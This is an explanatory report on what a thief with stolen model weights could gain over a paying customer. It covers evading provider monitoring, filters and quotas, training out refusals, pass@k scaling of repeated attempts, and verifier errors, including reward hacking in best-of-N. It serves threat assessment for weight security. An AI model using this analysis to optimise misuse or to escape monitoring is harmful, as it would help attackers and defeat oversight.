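# Unlimited sampling and search with stolen AI model weights

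## What can someone with stolen weights do that a paying customer cannot?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their strongest language models on their own computers and charge customers for answers to requests sent over the internet. If a thief copied a model and ran it on other machines, no company would count the thief's requests, charge for them or read them. The thief could give the model one task thousands of times and keep whichever answer worked. Researchers disagree about how much this freedom would add to the harm a misuser could do, for example in cyberattacks or biology. The answer affects how heavily developers should guard their models.

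### Weights, inference and varying answers

A language model's abilities lie mainly in its weights, the numbers it learns in training. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a study of how to protect frontier models (the most capable of their time), gives reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The resulting weights are stored in files, terabytes in size, that a person with the right access can copy.

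Inference means running the trained model to produce output. The model reads and writes tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. The software around it usually picks one at random, weighted by probability, adds it to the text and repeats the step.

That random draw is why the same request can bring different answers. Suppose a mathematician wants a proof of a difficult lemma, written in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. Where the text reaches the choice of method, the model might give 60% to induction, 30% to contradiction and the rest to other openings. One run goes by induction and the next by contradiction, and because each later token depends on the earlier ones, the two proofs soon have little in common. For a request x, the probability of a whole answer made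 of tokens y₁ to y_T is a product:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

Adding up the probabilities of every answer that the Lean checker would accept gives p, the chance that one attempt succeeds. If p is 1%, a single request will almost certainly fail, even though the model can write a correct proof. More attempts raise the chance of getting one, at a rate that depends on p. Repeated attempts would not help if the software always chose the most probable token, because every run would then give much the same answer.

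### What a theft removes

A paying customer never receives the weights and reaches the model through an API, the interface for sending requests to a model on its provider's computers. The mathematician's request arrives with a key that identifies the account. The provider checks the key and confirms that the account is within its quota, a cap on requests, tokens or spending in a given time. Filters may scan the request, and later the answer, for dangerous content. The provider's machines run the model, count the tokens and add them to the bill. The provider may also keep a record of the exchange and review it later. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report lists real-time classifiers (programs that sort text into harmful and harmless), offline monitoring and access controls among the company's defences against chemical and biological misuse.

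RAND judges that, for someone who has the weights, "abusing the model without restrictions or monitoring is eminently feasible". It names two prerequisites, computing power for inference and the model's architecture, which is the structure into which the weights fit. RAND considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might infer it from them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) explains that design knowledge of this kind leaks more easily because a company can centralise its weights on secured servers, while its know-how spreads through code, documents and conversations.

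A theft removes three constraints. The first is the model's refusals together with the provider's filters. Developers train a model to refuse certain requests, and a copy of the weights keeps that training. But whoever holds the weights can train the refusals out, as Ansari (2026) acknowledges in *Beyond Training*, a survey of ways to govern inference. The filters are separate software that a copy of the weights does not include. For example, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 describes the two products as configurations of a single model. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 goes to a small number of trusted partners with the relevant safeguards lifted. A thief would get the same weights from either.

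The thief also avoids the developer's quota and prices, paying instead for hardware and electricity. RAND put the cost of inference in 2024 at under half a US cent per thousand tokens. At that rate, a thousand attempts at the lemma, each 20,000 tokens long, would cost less than $100. Prices and models have changed since, and the supply of suitable chips may limit a thief more than the cost per token does.

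Finally, someone with stolen weights can use the model without the provider seeing their requests. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) presents cases of misuse from December 2025 to August 2026. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude misuse report*, they include spying and weapons software, with links to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen. Anthropic could study these users because their requests ran through its computers. According to a commentary on the security blog ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic wants to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days because the separate steps of a hacking campaign or a bioweapons project can each look harmless, and the pattern emerges when someone reads them together. A thousand attempts at one harmful task would leave a long record on a provider's servers. If a thief makes those attempts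 on their own machines, the provider has no record of them and no account to close.

Unlimited sampling concerns the limits that quotas, prices and monitoring place on a paying customer's use of the model. Refusals matter here only because a customer may need many attempts to get past them, while a thief does not.

### Known thefts

As of early December 2026, no developer or government has publicly confirmed that an attacker stole the weights of a frontier model from a leading lab. The nearest precedents are leaks. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a model that was among the best of its day, and possibly a second, citing press reports on a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

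In several incidents in 2026, outsiders gained some of a model's value without its weights. A handful of users in a private Discord chat reportedly gained access to Anthropic's Mythos in April, on the day it was announced (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*). Anthropic said of an access incident that month that contractors at data-labelling vendors obtained an API key that gave access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks, and that nobody accessed any weights (summarised by ai.rud.is). US agencies have also accused six China-based firms of large-scale distillation, which means training their own models on the answers of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok (eSecurity Planet, 2026, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*). Distillation can transfer part of a model's ability, but not its original weights.

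The lack of a confirmed theft is weak reassurance, since a victim may not notice one or may keep quiet about it. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report on reviews that place OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below the third of RAND's five levels of weight security. Security at that level should stop criminal groups but not skilled government hackers. Anthropic objected that RAND did the assessments without access to its internal systems. Yet Anthropic's own August risk report reaches a similar conclusion, placing sophisticated insiders and state attackers with novel exploits outside the scope of its current protections.

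### Four ways to spend extra inference

A customer and a thief can use the same techniques to get more out of a model, but they differ in how much inference they can devote to those techniques and in who monitors their use. Ansari notes that such techniques sometimes use about as much compute as a small training run.

Repeated sampling is the simplest method. The mathematician requests the proof a thousand times, each time from scratch, and runs the Lean checker on every answer. The checker is a verifier, which means any test of whether an attempt succeeded. One accepted proof is enough, and the failed attempts use up only tokens and checking time. Because the attempts are independent, they can run in parallel on as many machines as are available.

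In best-of-N, the mathematician makes N attempts and keeps the one that a verifier or scoring model rates highest. If the checker only accepts or rejects, this amounts to repeated sampling. The methods differ when some valid attempts are better than others, for instance when the mathematician wants the shortest valid proof. Best-of-N can also be used when no checker exists. If the thousand proofs are in ordinary English, a second model can score them for plausibility, but its scores may be inaccurate and the top-rated proof may be wrong.

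Verifier-guided search uses feedback before an attempt is complete. After each step of a proof, Lean can report whether the step is valid and what remains to be proved. A search program can sample twenty possible next steps from the model, discard the invalid ones, extend the few that leave the least to prove, and return to an earlier step when an attempt fails. This saves the tokens that repeated sampling would spend on finishing proofs that went wrong early on. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) describes a similar method in AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, which ran its neural network thousands of times while exploring moves and countermoves. The network and search together predicted winning moves better than the network alone, but used much more compute. AlphaGo Zero's search was guided by the network's own estimates of who would win, which are less reliable than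 Lean's check of whether a step is valid.

The remaining option is one longer attempt. The mathematician asks once and allows a larger token budget, the total number of tokens the model may read and write on that attempt. The model can then write out intermediate reasoning, test a special case, find an error and try another route. This needs no outside verifier, though one helps to check the final answer. A long attempt is harder to speed up by adding machines, because each token depends on those before it.

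These methods all draw on the same supply of tokens. Someone with two million tokens can make a hundred attempts of 20,000 tokens each or, if the model can handle a text that long, a single attempt of two million. Many short attempts suit a lemma that needs one lucky idea, while a long attempt suits a lemma that needs many steps in the right order. People also combine the methods, for example by running several long attempts and checking each one.

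### The claim to be tested

The claim is that unmetered access gives a misuser substantially more uplift than metered access. Uplift is how much a tool raises a misuser's chance of success. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* measures uplift against having no AI, and looks at an operation's speed, scale and depth. Theft should be measured against a higher baseline, which is a customer with the same aims who uses the same model through an API. Harm that this customer could already do does not count towards the claim.

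A rule of thumb from Ord suggests why the effect might be large. Ord estimates a model's effective scale, in powers of ten, as the scale of its initial training plus 0.7 times the scale-up in inference. A hundredfold increase in inference (two powers of ten) would therefore be worth 1.4 powers of ten in training, or about 25 times the training compute. Ord adds that someone could apply a far higher multiplier, such as 100,000, to a few important tasks and reach the level of a new tier of model. A determined misuser would probably concentrate inference in this way. But the rule is rough, and Ord also observes that many techniques plateau no matter how much inference is added, and that the gains are greatest where a solution can be objectively verified, as in some mathematics and programming.

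Ord, however, concludes that securing weights could become less important. If training stalls at about the level of GPT-4 while inference per task grows a hundredfold, a thief saves only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which falls about fourfold each year, and still has to pay for all the inference. GovAI's version of the argument, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, makes the milder claim that rapid growth of inference would "somewhat lower" the importance of securing weights. But the stall was one of several scenarios in early 2025. Models have since moved well beyond GPT-4, and stealing the weights of a stronger model saves a thief more. Ord also assumes that the thief runs the model on a commercial scale, whereas someone with a single target needs much less inference. The cost of inference is still a sound objection, because a thief needs chips to run the stolen model.

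Anthropic expects the incentive to steal weights to grow. According to ai.rud.is, the company argues in its August report that stricter customer checks and defences against distillation make other ways to get inference without safeguards more expensive, so weight theft becomes more attractive by comparison. This argument does not establish how much attackers would gain from the theft.

Someone with stolen weights could have an advantage over a paying customer through volume or secrecy. Volume helps if the chance of success on a harmful task keeps rising beyond the number of attempts a customer could buy, the thief has the hardware to make the extra attempts, and the thief can recognise a success. To test this, researchers could run the same model on the same task with a customer's budget and then with a much larger one. If the success rate levels off within the customer's budget, removing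 the limit would add little. Secrecy helps if a customer could afford enough attempts but the provider would notice and close the account before any succeeded. Even a modest number of private attempts could then help the thief a great deal. How much secrecy adds depends on how often and how early monitoring stops misuse. Either advantage shrinks if a model anyone can legally download does the same task nearly as well.

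## How does the chance of success grow with the number of attempts?

A short formula gives the chance of success on a single task after any number of attempts. Researchers usually measure success on a collection of tasks, and the average across them rises along a different curve. Which curve applies to a misuser depends on whether they have one goal or many acceptable ones.

### One task

An attempt at the mathematician's lemma that succeeds with probability p fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the odds of another, two attempts both fail with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The rest of the probability is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, which researchers call pass@k:

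pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

At p = 1%, a hundred attempts give a 63% chance of at least one valid proof. Solving the formula for k gives the number of attempts needed for a chosen chance of success s:

k = ln(1 − s) / ln(1 − p)

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, it takes 299 attempts to have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. It takes 2,995 attempts at 0.1% and 29,956 at 0.01%. When the chance per attempt, p, is small, the number needed is about 3/p. At 20,000 tokens per attempt and RAND's 2024 prices, the three sets of attempts would cost less than $30, $300 and $3,000, respectively.

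Suppose a customer can make 300 attempts before reaching a quota, and a thief with the same model can make 30,000. These hypothetical numbers illustrate where a hundredfold difference matters.

| Chance of success per attempt | Attempts needed for 95% | Customer's chance (300 attempts) | Thief's chance (30,000 attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 299 | 95% | over 99.9% |
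| 0.1% | 2,995 | 26% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 3% | 95% |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 0.3% | 26% |

The thief gains almost nothing on the easier tasks, because the customer will probably succeed too. The gain is largest when p is between about 1 in 300 and 1 in 30,000, and it shrinks again for harder tasks. The value of extra attempts therefore depends on how many harmful tasks fall in that range for a given model, which cannot be calculated from the formula.

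### Measurements on collections of tasks

Much of the later work on repeated sampling reuses data from *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), which covers five benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems. GSM8K and MATH contain mathematics questions in ordinary English. MiniF2F-MATH contains mathematics problems to be proved in Lean, and CodeContests contains competitive programming problems. SWE-bench Lite contains real issues from software projects on GitHub.

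Two Llama 3 models from Meta attempted each problem in the first four benchmarks 10,000 times, starting from scratch with the same prompt each time. One attempt at a SWE-bench issue is a long exchange in which the model searches and edits a codebase, so the researchers limited DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open-weight Chinese model, to 250 attempts per issue. They reported coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt, which equals pass@k averaged over the benchmark.

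Coverage on SWE-bench Lite rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, while the best system at the time solved 43% in a single attempt. Smaller models also improved with more attempts. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, went from solving 0.02% of CodeContests problems with one attempt to 7.1% with 10,000, a more than 300-fold increase. Pythia-160M, a tiny research model, went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH. Repetition could also make up for a weaker model. In the same software, five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite, while one attempt with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% and cost about five times as much. All these figures hold only if something can pick out the correct answer. Where nothing could check answers automatically, the usual ways of choosing among them stopped improving after about a hundred attempts.

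To describe the curves, Brown and colleagues fitted a formula with two constants, a and b, for each model and benchmark:

coverage ≈ exp(a × k^b)

Both constants are negative, so as k grows, a × k^b shrinks towards zero and coverage climbs towards 100%. The formula fitted most of the curves well but some poorly, including the one for the smaller Llama model on Lean proofs. Models from the same family had curves of similar shape, and a better model reduced the number of attempts needed by a roughly constant factor. For example, if one model needed ten times as many attempts as a larger one to reach 20% coverage, it also needed about ten times as many to reach 40%.

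None of the eight Pythia models, the largest with 12 billion weights, solved any CodeContests problem in 10,000 attempts at each. The researchers suspected that Pythia's training data contained too little code. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) reports that in the same data, the larger Llama model, though much stronger, also failed to solve 87 of 140 CodeContests problems in 10,000 attempts.

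These models are far weaker than today's, so the shape of the curves is more useful than the percentages. The shape follows from simple mathematics that applies to any model.

### Why the average follows a power law

Under the one-task formula, the chance of failure falls exponentially, so each additional batch of attempts of a given size multiplies it by the same factor. If 100 attempts leave a 37% chance of failure, 200 leave 13% and 1,000 leave almost none. But failure rates averaged over whole benchmarks fell much more slowly. They roughly followed a power law, in which each tenfold increase in attempts cuts failure by the same factor. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) checked individual problems in the data to explain this difference, and found that failure on each one did fall exponentially.

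This happens because tasks differ in difficulty. Take four tasks whose chances of success per attempt are 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%. Ten attempts at each solve 19% of them on average, a hundred attempts 43%, a thousand 68% and ten thousand 91%. Each tenfold increase solves roughly one more task, which adds about 25 percentage points. The chance of failure falls exponentially on every task, but it falls much sooner on easy tasks than on hard ones, so nearly all the remaining failures come from the hardest tasks.

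With many tasks, the sum over four becomes an integral. Write f(p) for the density of tasks at each value of p, so that f is high where many tasks share a similar difficulty. The share still unsolved after k attempts is:

1 − pass@k = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp

For large k, the chance that all k attempts fail, (1 − p)^k, is close to e^(−kp). This chance is near 1 when p is far below 1/k and near 0 when p is far above it. After 1,000 attempts, the unsolved tasks are therefore mostly those with p below about 1 in 1,000, and the shape of the curve depends on how many tasks have p close to zero.

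The theorem of Schaeffer and colleagues makes this exact. In words, the average failure rate follows a power law with exponent b if the density of tasks near p = 0 follows a power law with exponent b − 1. In symbols, for some positive constants C and b:

if f(p) ≈ C × p^(b−1) near p = 0, then 1 − pass@k ≈ C × Γ(b) × k^(−b) for large k

Γ(b), the gamma function, is a constant once b is known. Substituting z = kp in the integral pulls out the factor k^(−b) and leaves ∫ z^(b−1) e^(−z) dz, which is the definition of Γ(b). The original theorem concerns −log(pass@k), the quantity in the fitted formula above, but this is close to 1 − pass@k when coverage is high. A second theorem is the converse: under mild conditions, a power law in the average can arise only from a power-law density near zero. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (Levi, 2024) had already obtained the same kind of curve by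 assuming that difficulties follow a beta distribution.

The simplest case is a benchmark whose values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then b = 1, and the unsolved share is exactly 1/(k + 1), which is half after one attempt, a tenth after nine and a hundredth after 99. Real benchmarks have had more tasks with p near zero, which gives a smaller exponent. The exponents that Schaeffer and colleagues fitted for the Pythia models on MATH rose with model size from 0.19 to 0.37, and Levi found a typical value of about 0.35 in the same body of data. With an exponent of 0.3, ten times the attempts halves the unsolved share, since 10^(−0.3) is about 0.5. A thousand times the attempts cuts it to an eighth, and cutting it to a tenth takes more than 2,000 times as many.

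The fits are approximate over the full range. For Pythia-160M on MATH, the constants that Schaeffer and colleagues report imply coverage of 0.14% with one attempt and 61% with 10,000, but measured coverage was 0.27% and 57%.

Some collections of tasks do not follow a power law. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026), a paper on training methods, proves that if the density of success rates drops steeply enough near zero, so that almost no task is nearly impossible, the unsolved share falls faster than any power of the number of attempts, k. Schaeffer and colleagues observed this faster fall for one Llama model under repeated jailbreak attempts, because every harmful request in the test succeeded within the budget.

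The exponent therefore depends on both the model and the set of tasks. If a benchmark's hardest problems were removed, the same model would show a steeper curve. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that power laws are common partly because people design benchmarks with a spread of difficulty, and partly because researchers prefer to publish striking patterns. Nobody has shown that the tasks a misuser cares about have a similar spread of difficulty.

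### One goal, with p unknown

When a person has a single goal, such as breaking into one particular network, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. If each attempt has a probability p of 1% of succeeding, a few hundred attempts will almost certainly be enough, regardless of the average over other tasks. But the person does not know p in advance, and each failure is evidence that p is low.

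The mathematics of the average curve also describes this learning. Suppose the person's goal resembles a random draw from a collection of problems with exponent 0.3. After n failures, the expected chance that the next attempt succeeds is about 0.3/n, by a formula that *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) derives for the problems still unsolved after n rounds. After 1,000 failures, that chance is 0.03%. The chance of at least one success in the next 9,000 attempts is about 50%, because going from 1,000 attempts to 10,000 halves the unsolved share. A customer with a quota of 1,000 attempts would have to stop before making them, but a thief could carry on. The extra attempts may be worthwhile if each costs cents, but may not be if each needs hours of scarce hardware.

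The calculation is too optimistic if the model lacks an ability the task requires. In principle p is almost never exactly zero, because a model that samples from all its possible tokens gives every text some tiny probability. Brown and colleagues note that unlimited attempts would then solve everything. But if p is one in a trillion, a thief with 30,000 attempts, or even 30 million, is in practice no better off than a customer with 300.

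Repeated failure doesn't show whether a task is impossible for a model or just very hard. If a model fails 10,000 times in a row, we can be 95% confident that p, its chance of success per attempt, is below about 0.03%. But if p were 0.03%, another 30,000 attempts would almost certainly include at least one success. The 87 CodeContests problems that the larger Llama model never solved could therefore be either impossible or very hard for it, and Singh and Singh warn against concluding from zero successes that the model has no chance of success.

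### When attempts repeat the same mistake

The formula requires independent attempts with the same p. Brown and colleagues met this condition by using one fixed prompt and letting no attempt see another. Independent attempts can still share the same error. If a model has learned something false about the lemma, it may rely on it in nearly every attempt, in which case p is close to zero and repetition achieves little.

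Attempts can also be dependent in the strict sense. A thousand runs might all start from one plan that the model wrote earlier. If the plan is wrong they will probably all fail, and they amount to little more than one attempt. Levi models dependence with an effective number of independent attempts, in which the i-th attempt counts for only i^(−κ) of a full one:

k_eff = 1 + 2^(−κ) + 3^(−κ) + … + k^(−κ)

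With κ = 0, every attempt counts in full. With an illustrative value of κ = 0.5, 10,000 attempts count as about 199. For a task with p = 1%, that lowers the chance of success from near certainty to 86%.

Levi found that this model fitted the benchmark curves well at large k, even with all tasks equally hard. So an average curve alone cannot show whether returns diminish because some tasks are very hard or because attempts repeat one another. In *Large Language Monkeys*, the study's design means that hard tasks are the cause. For a misuser's own attempts, either could be the cause. More variety helps against repetition, but a task beyond the AI model's ability needs a better model or outside help.

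A user can change p as well as k. Singh and Singh point out that p depends on the whole setup, including the prompt, the length limit and the way answers are scored. Brown and colleagues suggest varying the prompts, giving the model feedback from the checker and letting it see earlier attempts. They cite AlphaCode, a DeepMind system for competitive programming that used different labels to vary its samples and kept improving up to a million samples per problem.

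Feedback can greatly reduce the number of attempts a task needs. Suppose a task has ten steps, each with a 50% chance of success. A complete attempt succeeds about once in a thousand tries. If the user can check each step and repeat only the failed ones, the whole task takes about 20 step-attempts on average. Curves measured with independent attempts may therefore understate what a skilled user could get from the same number of tokens. But each attempt with feedback uses more tokens, and feedback doesn't always help. In preliminary experiments by Meir and colleagues, showing a model its previous wrong answer solved fewer problems for the same budget than spreading fresh attempts over many problems.

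### One target against many

Some people who misuse stolen weights do not need a particular target. A criminal who wants money may accept any company whose defences fail, while a spy may need one ministry's files. With the same budget, their results can differ greatly.

If a large pool of targets is divided equally among the four difficulties used earlier (success rates of 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% per attempt), a person who picks one target at random and attempts it 100 times has a 43% chance of succeeding at least once. A person who attempts 100 random targets once each has a 94% chance. The average value of p is 2.8% in both cases. Putting that average into the one-task formula gives the right answer for 100 different targets but greatly overestimates the chance for 100 attempts at the same target, because picking a hard target lowers the odds of all 100 attempts.

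Meir and colleagues studied the same choice for someone who wants to solve as many problems as possible on a fixed budget. One policy is to stay with each problem until the model solves it. When the exponent is below 1, the average number of attempts per problem is infinite under this policy, because a few nearly impossible problems use up the budget. The number of solved problems grows only as the budget raised to the power of the exponent, so with an exponent of 0.3, multiplying the budget by ten roughly doubles the number solved. The other policy is to move to a new problem after every failure and return to the failures later. In a very large pool, the number solved grows in proportion to the budget. The researchers prove that moving on after every failure is the best policy of its kind, however the problems vary in difficulty.

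In experiments on GSM8K, a small Llama model solved 81% of the problems in one round when it moved on after each attempt, compared with 34% for the same number of attempts under the stubborn policy. On SWE-bench Lite, moving on reached the same coverage with 17 to 36 times fewer attempts.

A misuser with many acceptable targets could get close to a hundred times the successes from a hundred times the attempts, until the easy targets run out. Only hard targets then remain, and returns diminish again. The first success may take very few attempts, well within a customer's budget, so a larger budget mainly increases the number of victims. For a misuser with a single hard target, a larger budget may determine whether they succeed at all.

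The same reasoning applies when many different routes lead to one goal. A person who can try fifty unrelated approaches needs only one of them to work. The number of separate routes varies among real harmful projects.

### Predicting large budgets from small tests

A developer that wants to know what a thief could do with 10,000 attempts per task might prefer to run a few dozen and extrapolate. Researchers who run n attempts per task can estimate pass@k directly for any k up to n, but for larger k they have to assume something about how difficulty varies across tasks.

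The common way to predict success at large k is to fit a straight line to the curve on logarithmic scales. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) shows why this often fails. The points on the curve all come from the same attempts, so they are not independent, and some are much noisier than others. The power law may also appear only at values of k larger than those tested. In the paper's comparisons, the straight line sometimes predicted success rates above 100%. An earlier method by Schaeffer and colleagues, which first fits the spread of difficulties, did better but consistently underestimated success at large k. In a safety test, that error would understate the risk.

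Their alternative fits a beta distribution directly to the counts of successes and failures, and uses most of the attempts on the problems that look hardest. Easy problems add little information, since a problem with a 25% chance and one with a 75% chance are both solved within a few attempts. The method came closest to the true values when checked against 10,000 real attempts per problem in mathematics, programming and jailbreak tests. It covers only fresh attempts with a fixed p, so it leaves out users who learn from their failures. Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that their data cannot resolve values of p below 1 in 10,000, and that AI companies need forecasts for numbers of attempts several orders of magnitude higher.

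According to Singh and Singh, two collections of tasks can give identical results in every test of n attempts per task and still differ when more attempts are made. Testing more tasks, even an unlimited number, does not solve this, because the missing information comes from more attempts at each task. They calculated the full range of failure rates at 1,000 attempts consistent with a test of 16 attempts per task. For the larger Llama model on MATH, the range was 0.003% to 7.6%, a factor of more than 2,600, while the rate in the full data was 3.1%. On CodeContests the range was proportionally much narrower, from 50% to 78%, because most problems were either solvable early or not solved at all. With 64 attempts per task, the range on MATH shrank to between 3.08% and 3.19%. These ranges leave out the ordinary noise of a benchmark with only 128 problems, so a real test would be less certain.

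The beta distribution can also give misleading forecasts. On GSM8K, the same model solved all but one of the problems in more than 20% of attempts, and solved the exception 13 times in 10,000. The fitted distribution did not account for this one hard problem and underestimated the failure rate at 1,000 attempts by a factor of at least 85. A forecast could similarly fail to account for a single dangerous task that is much harder than the rest of a test set.

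The uncertainty is greatest for tasks whose chance of success per attempt, p, is between 1 divided by the larger budget and 1 divided by the number of attempts in the test. A model rarely solves these tasks in the test but often solves them with the larger budget. If the test is about as large as a customer's quota, these are also the tasks on which a thief gains most from extra attempts. For example, if a model fails a task in all 16 test attempts, p could still be as high as 17%, at 95% confidence.

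Singh and Singh recommend testing each task at least as many times as the budget being assessed, and labelling any estimate beyond that number as a forecast that depends on its assumptions. A developer has the hardware to do this for budgets of thousands of attempts, but also needs a way to score that many answers automatically.

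## When do extra attempts yield a result the attacker can use?

A thief who has 30,000 answers to one request still has to find one that works. For the mathematician's lemma, the proof checker Lean can test each answer automatically. Many harmful tasks have no comparable checker, and pass@k counts a working answer as a success even if the thief couldn't identify it.

### Having a correct answer and finding it

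Brown and colleagues measured the difference on MATH, a benchmark where no program can check the reasoning. When the smaller Llama model's attempts per question increased from 100 to 10,000, the share of questions with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. The researchers identified the correct answers using the benchmark's answer key, which a user with a new question wouldn't have. They therefore also tried choosing a final answer without the key. They took the most common answer, the answer that a reward model (a model that scores answers for quality) rated highest, or the winner of a vote weighted by those scores. Over the same range of attempts, the share of questions answered correctly by the best of these methods rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%.

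Voting fails because the questions that extra attempts solve are ones the model rarely answers correctly. Suppose a model gives the correct answer once in 1,000 attempts and the same wrong answer once in 5. After 10,000 attempts, the correct answer has about 10 votes and the wrong one about 2,000, and more attempts only make it more certain that the wrong answer wins.

A better judge could pick out more of the correct answers. The researchers read 105 chains of reasoning behind correct answers to GSM8K questions and found more than 90% of them sound, even on questions that the model rarely got right. So correct attempts differ visibly from lucky guesses. The reward model was also small by present standards, and a current model would probably choose better. A thief could use the stolen model as the judge, but a customer could do the same through the API.

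### Checkers that accept wrong answers

Some verifiers are less reliable than Lean but still right most of the time. They can reject a correct answer (a false negative) or accept a wrong one (a false positive).

False negatives mostly cost extra attempts. Brown and colleagues found that for 35 of 122 CodeContests problems, the official tests failed at least one solution that the benchmark itself lists as correct. A model can still pass such tests if it keeps trying. False positives do more damage, as Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, argue, because further attempts keep producing them at the same rate. Let p be the chance that an attempt is correct, c the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then:

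P(correct | accepted) = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

The formula does not include the number of attempts, so making more attempts does not change the share of accepted answers that are correct. Suppose that one answer in 1,000 is correct, and that the verifier accepts every correct answer but also one wrong answer in 100. A thousand attempts then yield about 11 accepted answers, 10 of them wrong, and a hundred thousand attempts yield about 1,100, with 1,000 wrong. In both cases, an attacker who has to act on a single accepted answer has about a 9% chance of being right.

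The table gives the share of accepted answers that are correct, assuming that the verifier accepts every correct one.

| Chance of success per attempt | Accepts 1 wrong answer in 100 | Accepts 1 in 10,000 | Accepts 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 91% | 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 50% | 99% |

A verifier is reliable only if it accepts wrong answers much more rarely than the model produces correct ones. In the earlier comparison between 300 and 30,000 attempts, the thief gained most on tasks with p between about 1 in 300 and 1 in 30,000. At the harder end of that range, even a verifier that accepts only 1 in 10,000 wrong answers would accept more wrong answers than correct ones.

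The ceiling is less strict for someone who can try the accepted answers for real, one after another. In the example, the verifier cuts the expected number of real trials from 1,000 to 11. Eleven trials are no obstacle if each is easy and private, but they may be if a failure alerts the victim or uses up a month of laboratory work. A second check with the same error rate would raise the share of correct answers from 1 in 11 to 10 in 11, but only if its errors are unrelated to the first check's. Wrong answers that pass one set of tests often have a flaw that similar tests also miss.

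Stroebl and colleagues tested the argument on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of small programming tasks whose original tests miss some bugs. They let models retry until a program passed the original tests, then checked it against a much larger hidden set. The programs that passed the original tests failed the hidden ones more often when they came from weaker models. For several weak models, these programs were correct less often than a single attempt by OpenAI's GPT-4o, so no number of attempts would have matched its accuracy.

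For some models, the share of false positives also grew sharply with more attempts, because the remaining unsolved tasks were hard ones, where wrong programs outnumber correct ones. For a small Llama 3.1 model, the researchers estimated a success rate of 87% on easy tasks and 13% on hard ones, and the tests accepted a quarter of the wrong programs. By the formula above, an accepted program is correct about 96% of the time on an easy task and 37% of the time on a hard one.

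How much this matters depends on how much harm a mistake does. When Stroebl and colleagues assumed that a false positive does four times as much harm as a correct program does good, the best policy for all four models they compared was to give up after at most five attempts. When they assumed more harm, it was sometimes best not to try at all. When they assumed little harm, some models gained from many more attempts. These numbers come from small coding tasks and older models, but the trade-off is general. A criminal who probes thousands of companies loses little when one attempt fails, while a spy with a single target may lose the only opportunity.

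### Choosing the highest score

When the scoring model is imperfect, more attempts can make the results of best-of-N worse, because selection picks out answers that exploit the scorer's errors. Researchers call this reward hacking. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a small Llama model answer each question up to 512 times and kept the answer that a reward model preferred. On GSM8K, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% at 512 attempts. On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) reports the same rise and fall, and *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a proof that reward hacking is inevitable in best-of-N when N is large.

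Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain when this happens. Best-of-N succeeds only if the highest-scoring correct answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the highest of n scores is roughly:

μ + σ√(2 ln n)

The second term grows with n, and it grows faster for the group with the wider spread. With few attempts, the group with the higher average tends to win. With many attempts, the wider group does. If correct answers (c) have the higher average but wrong answers (w) have the wider spread, the wrong ones catch up at about:

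n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

Suppose correct answers average 6 points with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers average 4 points with a standard deviation of 1.5. The formula gives an n* of about 3,000, where the best answer in each group scores about 10. Beyond that, the top-scoring answer is more likely to be wrong. This version of the formula ignores how common each group is. When correct answers are rare, the best of them tends to score lower, so the best wrong answer matches it after fewer attempts.

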